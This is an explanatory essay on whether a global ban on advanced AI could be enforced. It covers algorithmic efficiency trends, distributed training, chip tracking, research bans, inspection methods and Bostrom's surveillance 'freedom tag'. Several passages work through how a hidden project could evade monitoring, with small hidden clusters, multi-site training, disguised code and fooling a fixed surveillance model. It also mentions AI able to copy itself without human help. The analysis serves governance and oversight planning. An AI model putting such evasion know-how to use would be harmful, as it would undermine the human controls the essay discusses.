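Researchers measure algorithmic progress by the computing needed to train a model to a fixed level of ability. If reaching a certain test score takes 10^25 FLOP of training one year and 10^24 the next, efficiency has improved tenfold. The measure includes gains from better training data as well as from better algorithms.

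Researchers commonly estimate the rate in one of two ways. One is to pick a test score, find the models that each reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and draw a line through them. The other is to fit a statistical model that relates training compute, ability and release date across many AI models. Both rely on rough estimates of training compute, because developers often keep the real figures secret.

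Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, 2026) collects the main estimates of how fast the computing needed to reach a given level of AI performance is falling. A 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues estimated that it falls threefold a year, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated sixfold. The highest figure comes from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (MIRI, 2025).

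| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in computing | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Models from 2012 to 2023, first stage of training only | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly the first stage of training | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI | Models from 2023 to 2025, including some later training | 16-fold or 60-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Ho's own guess, 2026 | All training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

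The figure of about 60 is a weighted average that depends heavily on one result. Scher drew a separate line for each of a dozen test scores, and the lines implied yearly improvements from twofold to 30,000-fold, with a median of 16. Without the steepest line, the weighted average falls to about 25. In the comments on the full version, a critic argued that such a wide spread makes the method unreliable, and that developers increasingly tune their models to the tests. Scher agreed that nobody should trust the exact number, but said that even the lower results were mostly well above three.

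The estimates also measure different things. Scher measured how quickly others catch up with an ability that some model already has, which is easier than reaching it first. Distillation from a stronger model helps a great deal with catching up. In Ho's example, DistilBERT kept 97% of an earlier model's abilities using 3% of the training compute, but that 3% excludes the compute used to train the earlier model.

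Under a ban, the fast catch-up rates would apply mainly to abilities that AI already has. Someone trying to build a model more capable than any existing one would have no stronger model to learn from, and would probably progress more slowly.

### What the rates mean for a ban

The time needed for a given saving is

years = log(total reduction) ÷ log(yearly reduction).

Training a model on the scale of Grok 4 takes 40,000 H100s running for a year. Algorithms that were 100 times more efficient would cut that to 400 chips, too few for satellites to find, and a 2,500-fold improvement would cut it to 16.

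| Yearly fall in computing | Years until 400 H100s are enough | Years until 16 are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6.6 | 11 |
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 7.1 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| 60-fold | 1.1 | 1.9 |

Even at the slowest published rate, a ban that limited only computing would stop preventing models of this size within about seven years. A model that needed a hundred times as much computing as Grok 4 would take another 4.2, 2.0 or 1.1 years, depending on the published rate used, as shown in the 100-fold column.

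### Whether progress needs large training runs

These rates come from a period when training runs were growing very quickly. If algorithms improved because the runs grew, a halt to chip production would slow both.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found evidence for this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small models with and without particular improvements and measured how much computing each improvement saved. At that scale, all the improvements they tested together reduced the computing needed by less than tenfold. Adding published estimates for other improvements brought the total to less than a hundredfold, whereas an earlier estimate had put the total gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold.

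Most of the remaining gain seems to come from improvements that save more computing as training runs get larger. The most important is the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, which replaced the older LSTM. In the experiments, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing as the Transformer to reach a modest standard and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the larger runs of 2023 gives an advantage of several hundredfold. The Transformer and a better balance between model size and data together account for 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

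*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a simple model to show how a freeze on computing could affect AI progress. Economists usually assume that ability equals A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the amount of computing used for training. Better algorithms can then raise ability without limit, even if T is fixed. In an extreme alternative, better algorithms help only as long as A is smaller than T. Ability then stops rising at T², so a freeze on computing would eventually end progress.

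The truth is probably between the two. Gundlach and colleagues' largest models had under 30 million parameters, and Ho notes that they extrapolated over five orders of magnitude. He also points out that AI improved a good deal in 2025 although training computing grew little, and he attributes the improvement mainly to better data. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) describes an experiment that compared data and model designs from 2019 to 2025. Taken at face value, the result implies that most of the gains came from data. Developers may also have found algorithms that suit large runs because they were planning large runs, and under a freeze they would look for algorithms that suit small ones.

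Inventing an algorithmic improvement can take much less computing than benefiting from it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Peter Barnett, 2025) examined 36 improvements used in two leading open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half could have been developed on eight H100 chips. The experiments behind the Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in 28 hours.

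He concluded that limits on computing alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But he counted only the experiments in the published papers, leaving out failed attempts and later tests at full scale. The computing used to develop a typical improvement was also growing about 2.5-fold a year, and on that trend the median improvement in 2028 would take around 1,000 H100s. A survey by the University of Chicago's XLab, described in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, found that the largest advances had needed a lot of computing to develop and validate.

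A production halt on its own would leave researchers with tens of millions of chips, far more than experiments of this size require. It would slow algorithmic progress mainly by stopping the largest training runs from growing. Taking existing chips away from researchers would slow progress much more. Someone with eight hidden H100s could still have good ideas, but would struggle to learn which ideas worked at scale.

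### Why past rates cannot continue for ever

If training became 60 times more efficient every year, a run like Grok 4's would need less than one operation after about 15 years. At three times a year, reaching that point would take 56 years. The true minimum must be well above one operation, but nobody knows what it is. As with the estimates based on the human brain, the minimum matters much more for a permanent ban than for a ten-year one.

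Some estimates of past rates are already hard to believe. Ho calculates that if efficiency had improved tenfold a year, it would have improved about a millionfold in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. The two models' designs are not different enough to explain a gain that large. Distillation and better data can explain part of it, but distillation cannot make a model much better than the one it is trained to imitate.

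Progress has also depended on a few large breakthroughs. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the gains they measured to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, and a switch like that may not happen again for decades. Their results also depend on the baseline. The newer mixture-of-experts models appear to gain 63% in efficiency every year as they grow when compared with LSTMs, but have a constant twofold advantage over ordinary Transformers.

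### Training spread over many sites

Someone who needs thousands of chips might not have to keep them in one place. The obstacle is that the chips must constantly share corrections with each other. Training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 over home internet connections by the ordinary method would take about 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

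Newer methods need far less communication. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps and then shares only the overall change. It can compress that change by rounding and sending only the largest parts and saving the rest for later. The sites average the changes they receive and continue training from the same updated model.

The table shows three of the largest runs so far. The totals come from the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token.

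| Model | Parameters | Training FLOP | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Sites with at least 8 Nvidia B200 chips each |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | Not published | 48 A100s in five American data centres |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 330 contributors, mostly with consumer graphics cards |

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that their model performs about as well as Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, from 2023. Anyone with suitable chips could join the training run, which used about a thousandth as much computing as Grok 4's.

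TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos' Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* calls Orion-100B the largest decentralised run yet and puts its speed at about 65% of a single data centre's. Orion-100B has the most parameters, but 48 A100s would need about two and a half years to match the computing used to train Covenant-72B. *Agora* (2026) describes the 40-day Pluralis-8B run, which suggests that gaming cards in separate homes can train a small model together despite slow connections.

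Large companies work on these methods too. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) presents a version from Google. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), it was used to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions with 236 times less communication than the standard method and no loss of quality.

Epoch AI finds that the computation used in decentralised training runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. On those trends, decentralised runs would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts they will, because volunteers are unlikely to contribute enough chips this decade. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project ever, could have completed a training run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days.

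A secret project would have more trouble than these open ones. A run of 10^26 FLOP in a year would take 500 groups of 16 H100s, even with no loss of efficiency. Efficiency falls as the number of sites grows, and at the rate Epoch AI gives, the project would need more than 2,000 groups. Every site would need an operator who kept quiet, and inspectors could join any project that recruited volunteers publicly. Distributed training is therefore a greater danger when a government runs the sites, or when better algorithms have cut the number needed to a few dozen.

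### How governments could lose the ability to stop AI

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett asks what could make it impossible for governments to restrain AI later, even if they all wanted to. He describes 15 developments and judges how hard each would be to reverse.

| Reversal | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms; new and much more efficient kinds of AI; training a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing AI that can survive and copy itself without human help |
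| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chips; better distributed training; failed limits on research; dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
| Possible | Tampering with chip monitoring; political influence of AI companies; refusal of inspections; weak deterrence |

The five hardest to reverse all involve knowledge or software, which people can copy at almost no cost. Governments could order a company to delete a dangerous model, but Barnett says nobody knows how to prove that no copy remains. Ordinary training leaves copies on many chips and saves more as it runs.

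Many of these developments also make others worse. For example, if governments lose track of 10,000 chips, each improvement in algorithms lets the owners train more capable AI with them.

These ratings are Barnett's judgement, and some are debatable. Geopolitical change might reverse within a few years, while dependence on AI could become permanent. But his main distinction seems right. Governments that waited could still recover some control over hardware, though with more difficulty. They could not undo the spread of a method or a model. Barnett thinks they may not recognise the point of no return until they have passed it, so he advises them to act now by tracking chips and keeping chipmaking concentrated.

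### Models that people have already downloaded

Open-weight models are the clearest example of what governments cannot take back. The largest are about one terabyte, so they fit on a portable drive and take less than a day to download at 100 megabits a second. A government could order websites to remove them but could not find every private copy.

Barnett's plan would let people keep using today's models, because he does not consider them catastrophically dangerous. But he would restrict models that could help build a dangerous successor. Some current models may be close to having that ability, since developers already use them for research.

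Someone evading a ban could start from a downloaded model instead of from scratch, though they might not get much beyond it. The ban's designers would therefore have to assume that everyone has roughly the best open-weight model available on the day it begins. Each better model released before then would raise that starting point.

### AI that does AI research

A ban on research has mostly meant a ban on what human researchers do, but AI systems are taking over some of that work. As one sign of this, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's Codex software completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 2% a year earlier.

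If AI could do all the research, a secret project would no longer need to recruit rare experts, who might inform on it or whose disappearance might attract notice. Scher points out in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) that the project would then need only computing power. The same hidden chips could run both the AI researchers and their experiments.

Some people expect a much larger effect, in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster. Whether that happens depends partly on the returns to research. Each round of improvement comes more quickly than the last if doubling all the research ever done more than doubles efficiency, and more slowly if it less than doubles efficiency. Published estimates fall on both sides of that threshold.

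Ho thinks a shortage of computing would probably prevent a runaway process, since many improvements only work in large runs. He thinks there is about a 15% chance that algorithms would improve 100,000-fold in a year once AI does the research. A project with a few dozen hidden chips would be much more constrained than the companies he has in mind, with fewer AI researchers and very little computing left for experiments.

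Scher suggests keeping AI from becoming good at this work, for instance by allowing no more than 5% computer code in its training data. That could limit future models, but not those that already write software well. AIs that do research are easier to monitor than human researchers in one way, because inspectors can read everything an AI writes on a supervised chip without violating the AI's privacy, although its users might object.

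### What a research ban would forbid

Scher takes his framework from the MIRI draft treaty, which would limit research into algorithms, AI chips and distributed training. Some research would be illegal, and some would be legal but monitored. Scher does not say exactly which research governments should ban.

Governments would struggle to decide which research to ban. "Attention Is All You Need" presented the Transformer in 2017 as a better way to translate between languages. To ban it, reviewers would have had to foresee that a translation program would become the basis for general-purpose AI. Improvements that work best at large scale are especially hard to recognise, because they can look unimpressive in small experiments. And if better data is responsible for much of the progress, governments would also have to regulate how people select and clean text.

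A broad ban would cover more of the dangerous research but also more of the harmless research. A narrow ban would be easier to defend in court but easier to evade, since a researcher could describe a general improvement in algorithms as a medical or scientific tool.

### How inspectors would check

Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance or make violations less likely. They fall into four groups.

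| Target | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | Informants, intelligence agencies, interviews, search warrants | A determined state can protect its secrets |
| Known AI organisations | Resident inspectors, automatic review of code, monitoring of work computers | Staff can work elsewhere |
| Declared chips | Review of training code, data and AI conversations | Hidden chips remain unmonitored |
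| Spread of knowledge | Better security for algorithms, data and models | Small ideas are easy to leak |

Some of these measures have working precedents. Since 1978, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Similar rewards could make it expensive for a secret project to keep its staff loyal. Lie detectors are a weaker precedent, because American intelligence agencies use them but scientists have not shown that they are reliable for screening staff.

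One of the most useful checks would be for inspectors to review the code for every large training run at supervised data centres, looking for undeclared methods. Someone evading a research ban could test ideas on a few hidden chips, but would want a large cluster to train the final model. With these inspections in place, they would have to do the final training on hidden chips too.

Secret data centres are the hardest problem. Eight H100s were enough to develop about half of the improvements in Peter Barnett's study, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of that size. Inspectors would have to rely on people telling them about hidden chips.

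### How much a ban could slow research

Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut the effort spent on it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative. Most companies and researchers obey the law, and investors would not fund illegal work. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* makes the same argument but notes that some people would continue anyway.

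Cutting research effort by 90% would not necessarily cut progress by 90%. Large research communities duplicate a lot of work, and the researchers who continued might be unusually capable or determined. The table shows how long a hundredfold improvement would take if progress slowed by a factor of three or ten.

| Yearly fall before the ban | No research ban | Progress 3 times slower | Progress 10 times slower |
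|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4 years | 13 years | 42 years |
| 10-fold | 2 years | 6 years | 20 years |
| 60-fold | 1 year | 3 years | 11 years |

A research ban could therefore add years or decades to the delay from a halt in chip production. That makes it one of the most valuable parts of a long ban, even if it is badly enforced. It would add less time if AI did the missing researchers' work.

Secrecy would help as well. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that some developers need up to 61 times as much computing as others to reach the same ability. An evader without the best companies' methods might need dozens of times as many chips. But a government that already had those methods, or stole them, would lose little when publication stopped.

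### Who would be covered, and free speech

Inspectors would have to watch from thousands to tens of millions of people, depending on whom one counts. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable number. Inspectors could interview that many people regularly, since 250 interviewers who each saw 200 people a year could see 50,000.

The restrictions on those people could be severe. They might have to register their research plans, submit papers for approval and accept monitoring software on their work computers. Under the strictest version, they would work in secure rooms without their phones. Their work would also become less useful to others, because AI research depends heavily on public papers and shared code.

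American law has some precedents for such secrecy. The Atomic Energy Act makes nuclear weapon designs secret by default, whoever thinks of them, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government block the publication of certain patent applications. But weapon designs are a narrow subject with few civilian uses, while AI methods are used in medicine, science and ordinary software. A federal appeals court also ruled in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code. The government might still win a case about a proven danger, but it would struggle to defend a rule covering most of machine learning.

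Scher warns that governments could misuse these powers to suppress legitimate research or persecute opponents. Automatic review that showed inspectors only suspected violations would reduce that risk, as would a narrow list of forbidden topics and courts that could overrule the inspectors. Limits on publication would still restrict freedom, though much less than surveillance of whole populations would.

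The estimate that inspectors would have to watch tens of thousands of people is reasonable only while AI progress depends on rare skills and large computing clusters. If a few graphics cards were ever enough, inspectors would have to watch far more people.

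## What a global police state could and could not do

To prevent anyone from training advanced AI on a few graphics cards, governments would have to know what people did on their own computers. A state that watched everyone might manage that for a time, but it would need a lot of AI to watch them, and nobody could easily stop it from building more.

### What makes a police state

A police state has both universal surveillance and punishment without effective legal limits. Either can exist without the other, since a country can film every street and still have independent courts, and a dictatorship can jail its critics without watching everyone. Governments would not have to become police states to enforce a ban much more strictly than they enforce most treaties.

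| Arrangement | Whom it watches | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | Owners of chips, factories and data centres | The treaty and national courts |
| Strong treaty body | The same owners, and governments that may be cheating | Member states, which can overrule it or leave |
| World government under law | Whoever its laws allow | A constitution, courts and elections |
| Global police state | Everyone | Nothing effective |

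The MIRI draft treaty would create a strong treaty body. A world government under law would be riskier, because if it stopped obeying its courts, there would be no other country to object or take in refugees.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Nick Bostrom makes the best-known case for universal surveillance in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back, since a technology can't be un-invented. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

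His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, even in ways that more than 99% of the population strongly oppose.
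- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have very varied motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

"Devastation" means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Bostrom distinguishes four ways it could happen.

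| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small groups can easily cause mass destruction | A nuclear bomb made from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful states have strong reasons to do something devastating | A nuclear first strike that prevents retaliation |
| 2b | Very many people each gain by doing a little harm | Global warming several times worse than the real one |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

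He sees little hope in stopping technology generally, because that would mean ending invention almost everywhere. He also sees little hope in changing people's motives, because a single destructive person might be enough to cause a catastrophe. A general defence would therefore need both extremely effective policing, mainly against Type 1 dangers, and strong global governance, mainly against Type 2a dangers.

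Bostrom names AI as a possible Type 2a danger. In a race to superintelligence, the leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing to someone more reckless. Watching citizens does not solve that problem. Bostrom thinks it could make conflict between states worse, because the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that were good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their people.

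Matthew Barnett's scenario, in which training becomes cheap enough for small groups, looks more like Type 1, except that the people building AI would not need to want destruction to cause it. The essay *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* restates Bostrom's argument as three premises and doubts it partly because few people want a global catastrophe. That objection is fair when the danger is a bomb or a pathogen, but much weaker for a technology that people would build to get rich and that might be dangerous even if they meant well.

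Popular support would also be a problem. Bostrom argues for the power to suppress acts that nearly everyone condemns. More than a billion people use AI, so a ban on improving it would not start with near-universal support.

### The freedom tag

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what very intensive policing might look like. In it, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies what the wearer is doing from clues such as hand movements and nearby objects.

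If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can ask the wearer to explain or to show a better view, or can send an inspector, the police or a drone. Wearers who keep refusing to stop what they are doing may be arrested. Wearers can take the tag off only where other sensors cover them, as in most buildings and vehicles. Encryption would not protect anyone's computer, because the cameras could see the screen and the keyboard.

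The design has some safeguards. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until investigators need them, and both AI and people monitor the officers. In one variant, 100 random citizens watch each suspicious clip, and the authorities see it only if at least ten of those citizens think it needs investigating. In another, only people on a list of special concern wear tags. With independent courts, such a system would be mass surveillance but not necessarily a police state.

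Bostrom does not recommend building it, and he gives no overall judgement on whether the benefits would outweigh the harms. He chose the Orwellian name deliberately. He warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion or let an intolerant majority control every part of life, and that a world government could end political progress if the wrong group captured it. In a TED talk quoted in Futurism's *Big Brother*, he spoke of "huge downsides and indeed massive risks".

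Bostrom claims that the vulnerable world hypothesis gives one considerable reason for more surveillance, which other reasons might outweigh. Critics have sometimes missed this. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* attacks his case for a more powerful state, but its author admitted to some sloppy wording when a reader pointed out that Bostrom himself discusses the dangers of such a state.

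Nick Bostrom argues in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" that governments might have to build a global surveillance system in advance and leave it mostly unused. The system would take many years to build, while a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, might give only days of warning. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and admits that someone might activate the system to seize control. Requiring several independent bodies to consent before anyone could use it would be a partial safeguard. AI would probably give more warning than a pathogen, since the cost of training falls over years, though a sudden improvement in algorithms could shorten that warning.

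### Watching everyone with people

East Germany watched its population more closely than almost any other country has without modern computers. In 1989 its secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff and 189,000 informers for 16.4 million people. The table applies the same ratios to a world population of 8.3 billion.

| | East Germany, 1989 | Citizens for each one | Same ratio worldwide |
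|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff | 91,000 | 180 | 46 million |
| Informers | 189,000 | 87 | 96 million |
| Both | 280,000 | 59 | 142 million |

Forty-six million officers would be roughly twice the number of soldiers on active duty in the world. A force that size is not impossible, but it would fall far short of Bostrom's design. The Stasi opened letters, tapped telephones and collected gossip, but it did not watch everyone all day. Following one person through 16 waking hours takes two people working eight-hour shifts, so human watchers would have to outnumber everyone else two to one.

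The Stasi jailed and intimidated opponents for decades, yet it did not prevent the mass protests of 1989, and East Germany ceased to exist a year later. Most East Germans could also receive West German television at home, and by the 1970s the government had largely stopped trying to keep them from watching it. Far fewer people would want to train AI at home, but their neighbours would be even less likely to notice.

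### Watching everyone with machines

Modern states can use AI instead of human watchers. *Toward Resisting AI Enabled Authoritarianism* (Torr, Morse and Trager, 2025) describes machine learning as the "operating system" of surveillance today, which includes citywide face recognition and software that tries to predict crimes. Reading a feed from every person on Earth would take far more computing than these systems do.

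Suppose each tag produces 100 tokens a second, enough for roughly one low-resolution image and some speech. A model with 10 billion parameters needs 2 × 10^10 FLOP per token, which comes to 2 × 10^12 FLOP a second for each person and about 1.7 × 10^22 for everyone. At 40% utilisation, an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second with 16-bit numbers, so processing everyone's data would take about 42 million H100s.

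| Size of the model | H100s needed | Share of the mid-2026 chip stock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 4.2 million | 14% |
| 10 billion | 42 million | 135% |
| 100 billion | 420 million | 1,350% |

A small model could probably recognise a weapon, but telling forbidden AI research from ordinary programming is much harder and might take a large one. A sensible design would run the small model on everyone's footage and pass the most doubtful 1% to the large model. That would take about 8.4 million H100s, a little over a quarter of the world's stock.

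Universal surveillance conflicts with removing AI chips, because a government that destroyed the chips could not analyze the surveillance feeds. If it kept 8.4 million H100s for that purpose, it could use them to complete about 210 training runs a year on the scale of Grok 4. Officials who secretly diverted one chip in 200 could complete about one such run a year.

Hardwiring the surveillance model into chips would reduce this danger, but factories would have to make millions of those chips, and people would learn to fool a model that never changed. The authority would have to train new models to keep up, so it would need AI researchers and some chips capable of training.

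### What the tags would cost

Bostrom writes that if monitoring one person for a year came to cost around $140, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1% of world output. He assumes the $140 figure and gives no breakdown of it.

His percentage depends on how one measures output. In 2019, $140 for each of 7.7 billion people came to about $1.1 trillion. That was 1.2% of world output at market exchange rates, but 0.8% after adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries. Today the total would be about $1.16 trillion, or just under 1% of world output, which is roughly $120 trillion at market rates.

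The next table roughly estimates whether $140 would be enough, using the two-stage AI system and East Germany's ratio of officers. The prices of the tag and data are guesses.

| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| Tag | $100, replaced every three years | $33 |
| Data connection | 1 megabit a second at 10 cents a gigabyte | $390 |
| AI chips and electricity | 8.4 million H100s, replaced every four years | $9 |
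| Officers | One for every 180 people, on the world's average output per head | $80 |
| Total | | About $510 |

That is about 3.5% of world output, somewhat more than the world spends on its armed forces, so governments that badly wanted such a system could afford it. Most of the money pays for transmitting video. If the tags analysed the footage themselves and sent on only a tenth, the total would fall to about $160, close to Bostrom's figure, but everyone would then be wearing a small AI processor. Bostrom also expects the tags to reduce spending on police and prisons by preventing many ordinary crimes.

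### What the tags would catch and miss

According to Bostrom, whether such policing is feasible depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether they look different from permitted behaviour.

The tags would be good at finding hardware. Satellites cannot find a cluster of 100 chips, but its cooling is loud, and anyone who entered the building would carry their tag's cameras past it. A server with eight H100s would be hard to hide in a home. Training also takes weeks or months, so the authorities would have many chances to notice it.

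They would be much worse at recognising forbidden software. A person training a model on a gaming computer types some code, starts the program and leaves it running. On camera this looks the same as scientific computing or making an animated film. The long training time would not make detection much more likely if a disguise that fooled the AI on the first day kept working.

Even a very accurate system would raise many false alarms. Suppose 10,000 people are working on forbidden AI, and on a given day the system flags 99% of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else. It would raise 8.3 million false alarms that day, and only about one alarm in 840 would be genuine.

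Checking the false alarms would be affordable, requiring about 170,000 officers a day at ten minutes per alarm. The officers' mistakes would be a larger problem. If they wrongly sent someone to investigate just 1% of the false alarms, innocent people would receive 83,000 visits a day, or 30 million a year. Most of these visits would probably be to the world's tens of millions of software engineers. Bostrom suggests that after the destruction of several cities, the public might accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. The public would be much less likely to accept this if AI had not yet done any visible harm.

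Missed cases matter more for a permanent ban, because one success defeats it. If 1,000 groups tried over the years and the system missed 1% of them, about ten would succeed. To have an even chance of stopping all 1,000, the system could miss no more than about one in 1,400. Harsh punishment would reduce the number of attempts, but the possible profits would increase it.

Those profits would also pay for bribes. If one in 10,000 of the 46 million officers were corrupt, evaders could seek help from 4,600 officers. In Bostrom's design, AI watches the officers, but someone has to maintain that AI and decide whom it reports to.

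The authorities would probably exempt some places, such as military bases and intelligence agencies, and they could not monitor places where a government refused to take part. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) doubts that the major powers would willingly open their advanced software and hardware to one another's inspectors, which is a far smaller demand than putting cameras on their citizens. Bostrom compares a state that opts out to a failed state that shelters pirates, and notes that other states would have grounds for complaint. If complaints did not work, the system could become universal only through force.

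### How much longer a ban would last

Suppose inspectors can find clusters as small as 1,000 H100s without universal surveillance, and as small as eight with the tags. An evader would then have 1/125 as much computing power. The table shows how long better algorithms would take to compensate for that loss.

| Yearly fall in the computing needed | Years added by the tags |
|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2 |
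| 3-fold | 4 |
| 1.4-fold | 14 |
| 1.1-fold | 51 |

At the rates researchers have estimated for recent years, finding smaller clusters would delay AI by only a few more years. Universal surveillance could delay it for generations only if it nearly stopped research into algorithms as well. It might, because the tags would record what researchers wrote and said to one another, and few people would discuss a forbidden idea in front of a police camera. A police state would therefore prolong a ban mainly by suppressing thought and conversation, which is also what would make it so oppressive.

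### The rulers' own AI

Universal surveillance does not restrain the people who run it. They would have the chips, the researchers and the legal power to exempt themselves, and ordinary citizens could not inspect their data centres.

They would have reasons to use these advantages. If several police states enforced the ban in their own territories, each might fear that the others were cheating. A single world government would have no foreign rivals, but its leaders might still want AI to make them richer, extend their lives or defeat rivals at home. They might also want to replace their officers with more obedient automated police. In October 1989, East German security forces in Leipzig held back from attacking some 70,000 protesters, and the government fell within weeks.

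A committed leadership might resist these temptations because it feared losing control of AI. The ban would then depend on every later leadership sharing that fear. Dividing control of the chips among several institutions and letting outsiders inspect them would both help, but a government that accepted such limits would no longer be a police state.

### The danger of permanent tyranny

Some critics think a global police state could be as bad as the AI it was meant to prevent. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently ruining humanity's future, and a tyranny that never ended could count as one. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who took part in the same 2023 debate as Matthew Barnett, opposed a global pause partly because she thought the global government needed to enforce it would create an unacceptable risk of permanent tyranny.

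In 2008 the economist Bryan Caplan explained how such a regime might last. Totalitarian governments have often softened when an old leader died and the successors had less faith in the system. People could also see that freer countries were richer. Under a world government there would be no freer countries to compare with, and new technology could help it watch its subjects, choose loyal successors or keep one leader alive much longer. This mechanism is plausible, and Caplan guessed that there was a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand.

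Barnett worried that a ban would do damage that outlasted it. Decades after reunification, East Germans still voted differently from West Germans, and he thought distrust and corruption could persist in the same way. Over centuries, people might come to see a lack of technological progress as natural. He did not consider a permanent halt especially likely. He would have preferred a police state to a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but he thought the evidence for such a catastrophe was too weak.

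In a 2025 interview with the *New York Times*, the investor Peter Thiel suggested that the Antichrist would take over the world by talking constantly about existential risk and the need for regulation. His warning is a reason to distrust the motives of people who ask for unlimited powers, but the risks they describe may still be real.

A global police state that lasted as long as the Soviet Union (69 years) or North Korea (78 years so far) could delay advanced AI for decades, but its collapse would end the ban and might leave millions of chips unguarded. Preventing AI permanently would take a regime that never fell, which would have to be far more stable than any in history. Caplan fears such a regime because its tyranny would also be permanent.

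Another objection, from Milan Ćirković's *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, is that totalitarianism itself produces people who want to destroy civilisation. He names the effect after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards kill her father. A novel is weak evidence, but the idea also applies to people with better motives. Dissidents under a global tyranny might build forbidden AI because they saw it as their only chance of overthrowing the government.

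Ćirković would rather map possible technologies to find the dangerous ones before anyone builds them. Governments could then restrict those and leave most people alone. They can already do some of this with AI, because they know the largest training runs need specialized chips. Predicting which new algorithm will matter is much harder.

In a reply to Bostrom also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson notes that Bostrom has often pointed to future problems that more governance could help solve. A fair assessment would also count the problems that more governance could cause, which Bostrom mentions but deliberately does not weigh.

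### What supporters of a ban reply

Governments already control nuclear materials and dangerous chemicals without watching everyone. *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that banning one more technology would not lead to totalitarianism, just as nuclear arms treaties did not. It concedes that such a ban would be a serious step.

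The comparison holds as long as advanced AI needs rare equipment. Bostrom's own example of a bomb made from glass, metal and a battery shows what could happen if it didn't. Inspectors can guard a few uranium plants, but not every window and battery. Training AI on gaming cards would be closer to Bostrom's example, since tens of millions of people own them.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for acting before that happens. *How would stopping everyone be possible without installing spyware on every computer?* says that governments could close very large data centres and stop making the most advanced AI chips, and most people would hardly notice. Andrea Miotti makes a similar case in Persuasion's *Time for a Global Moratorium on Superintelligence*, warning that monitoring could become impossible within a few years if superintelligence can be built with far fewer resources.

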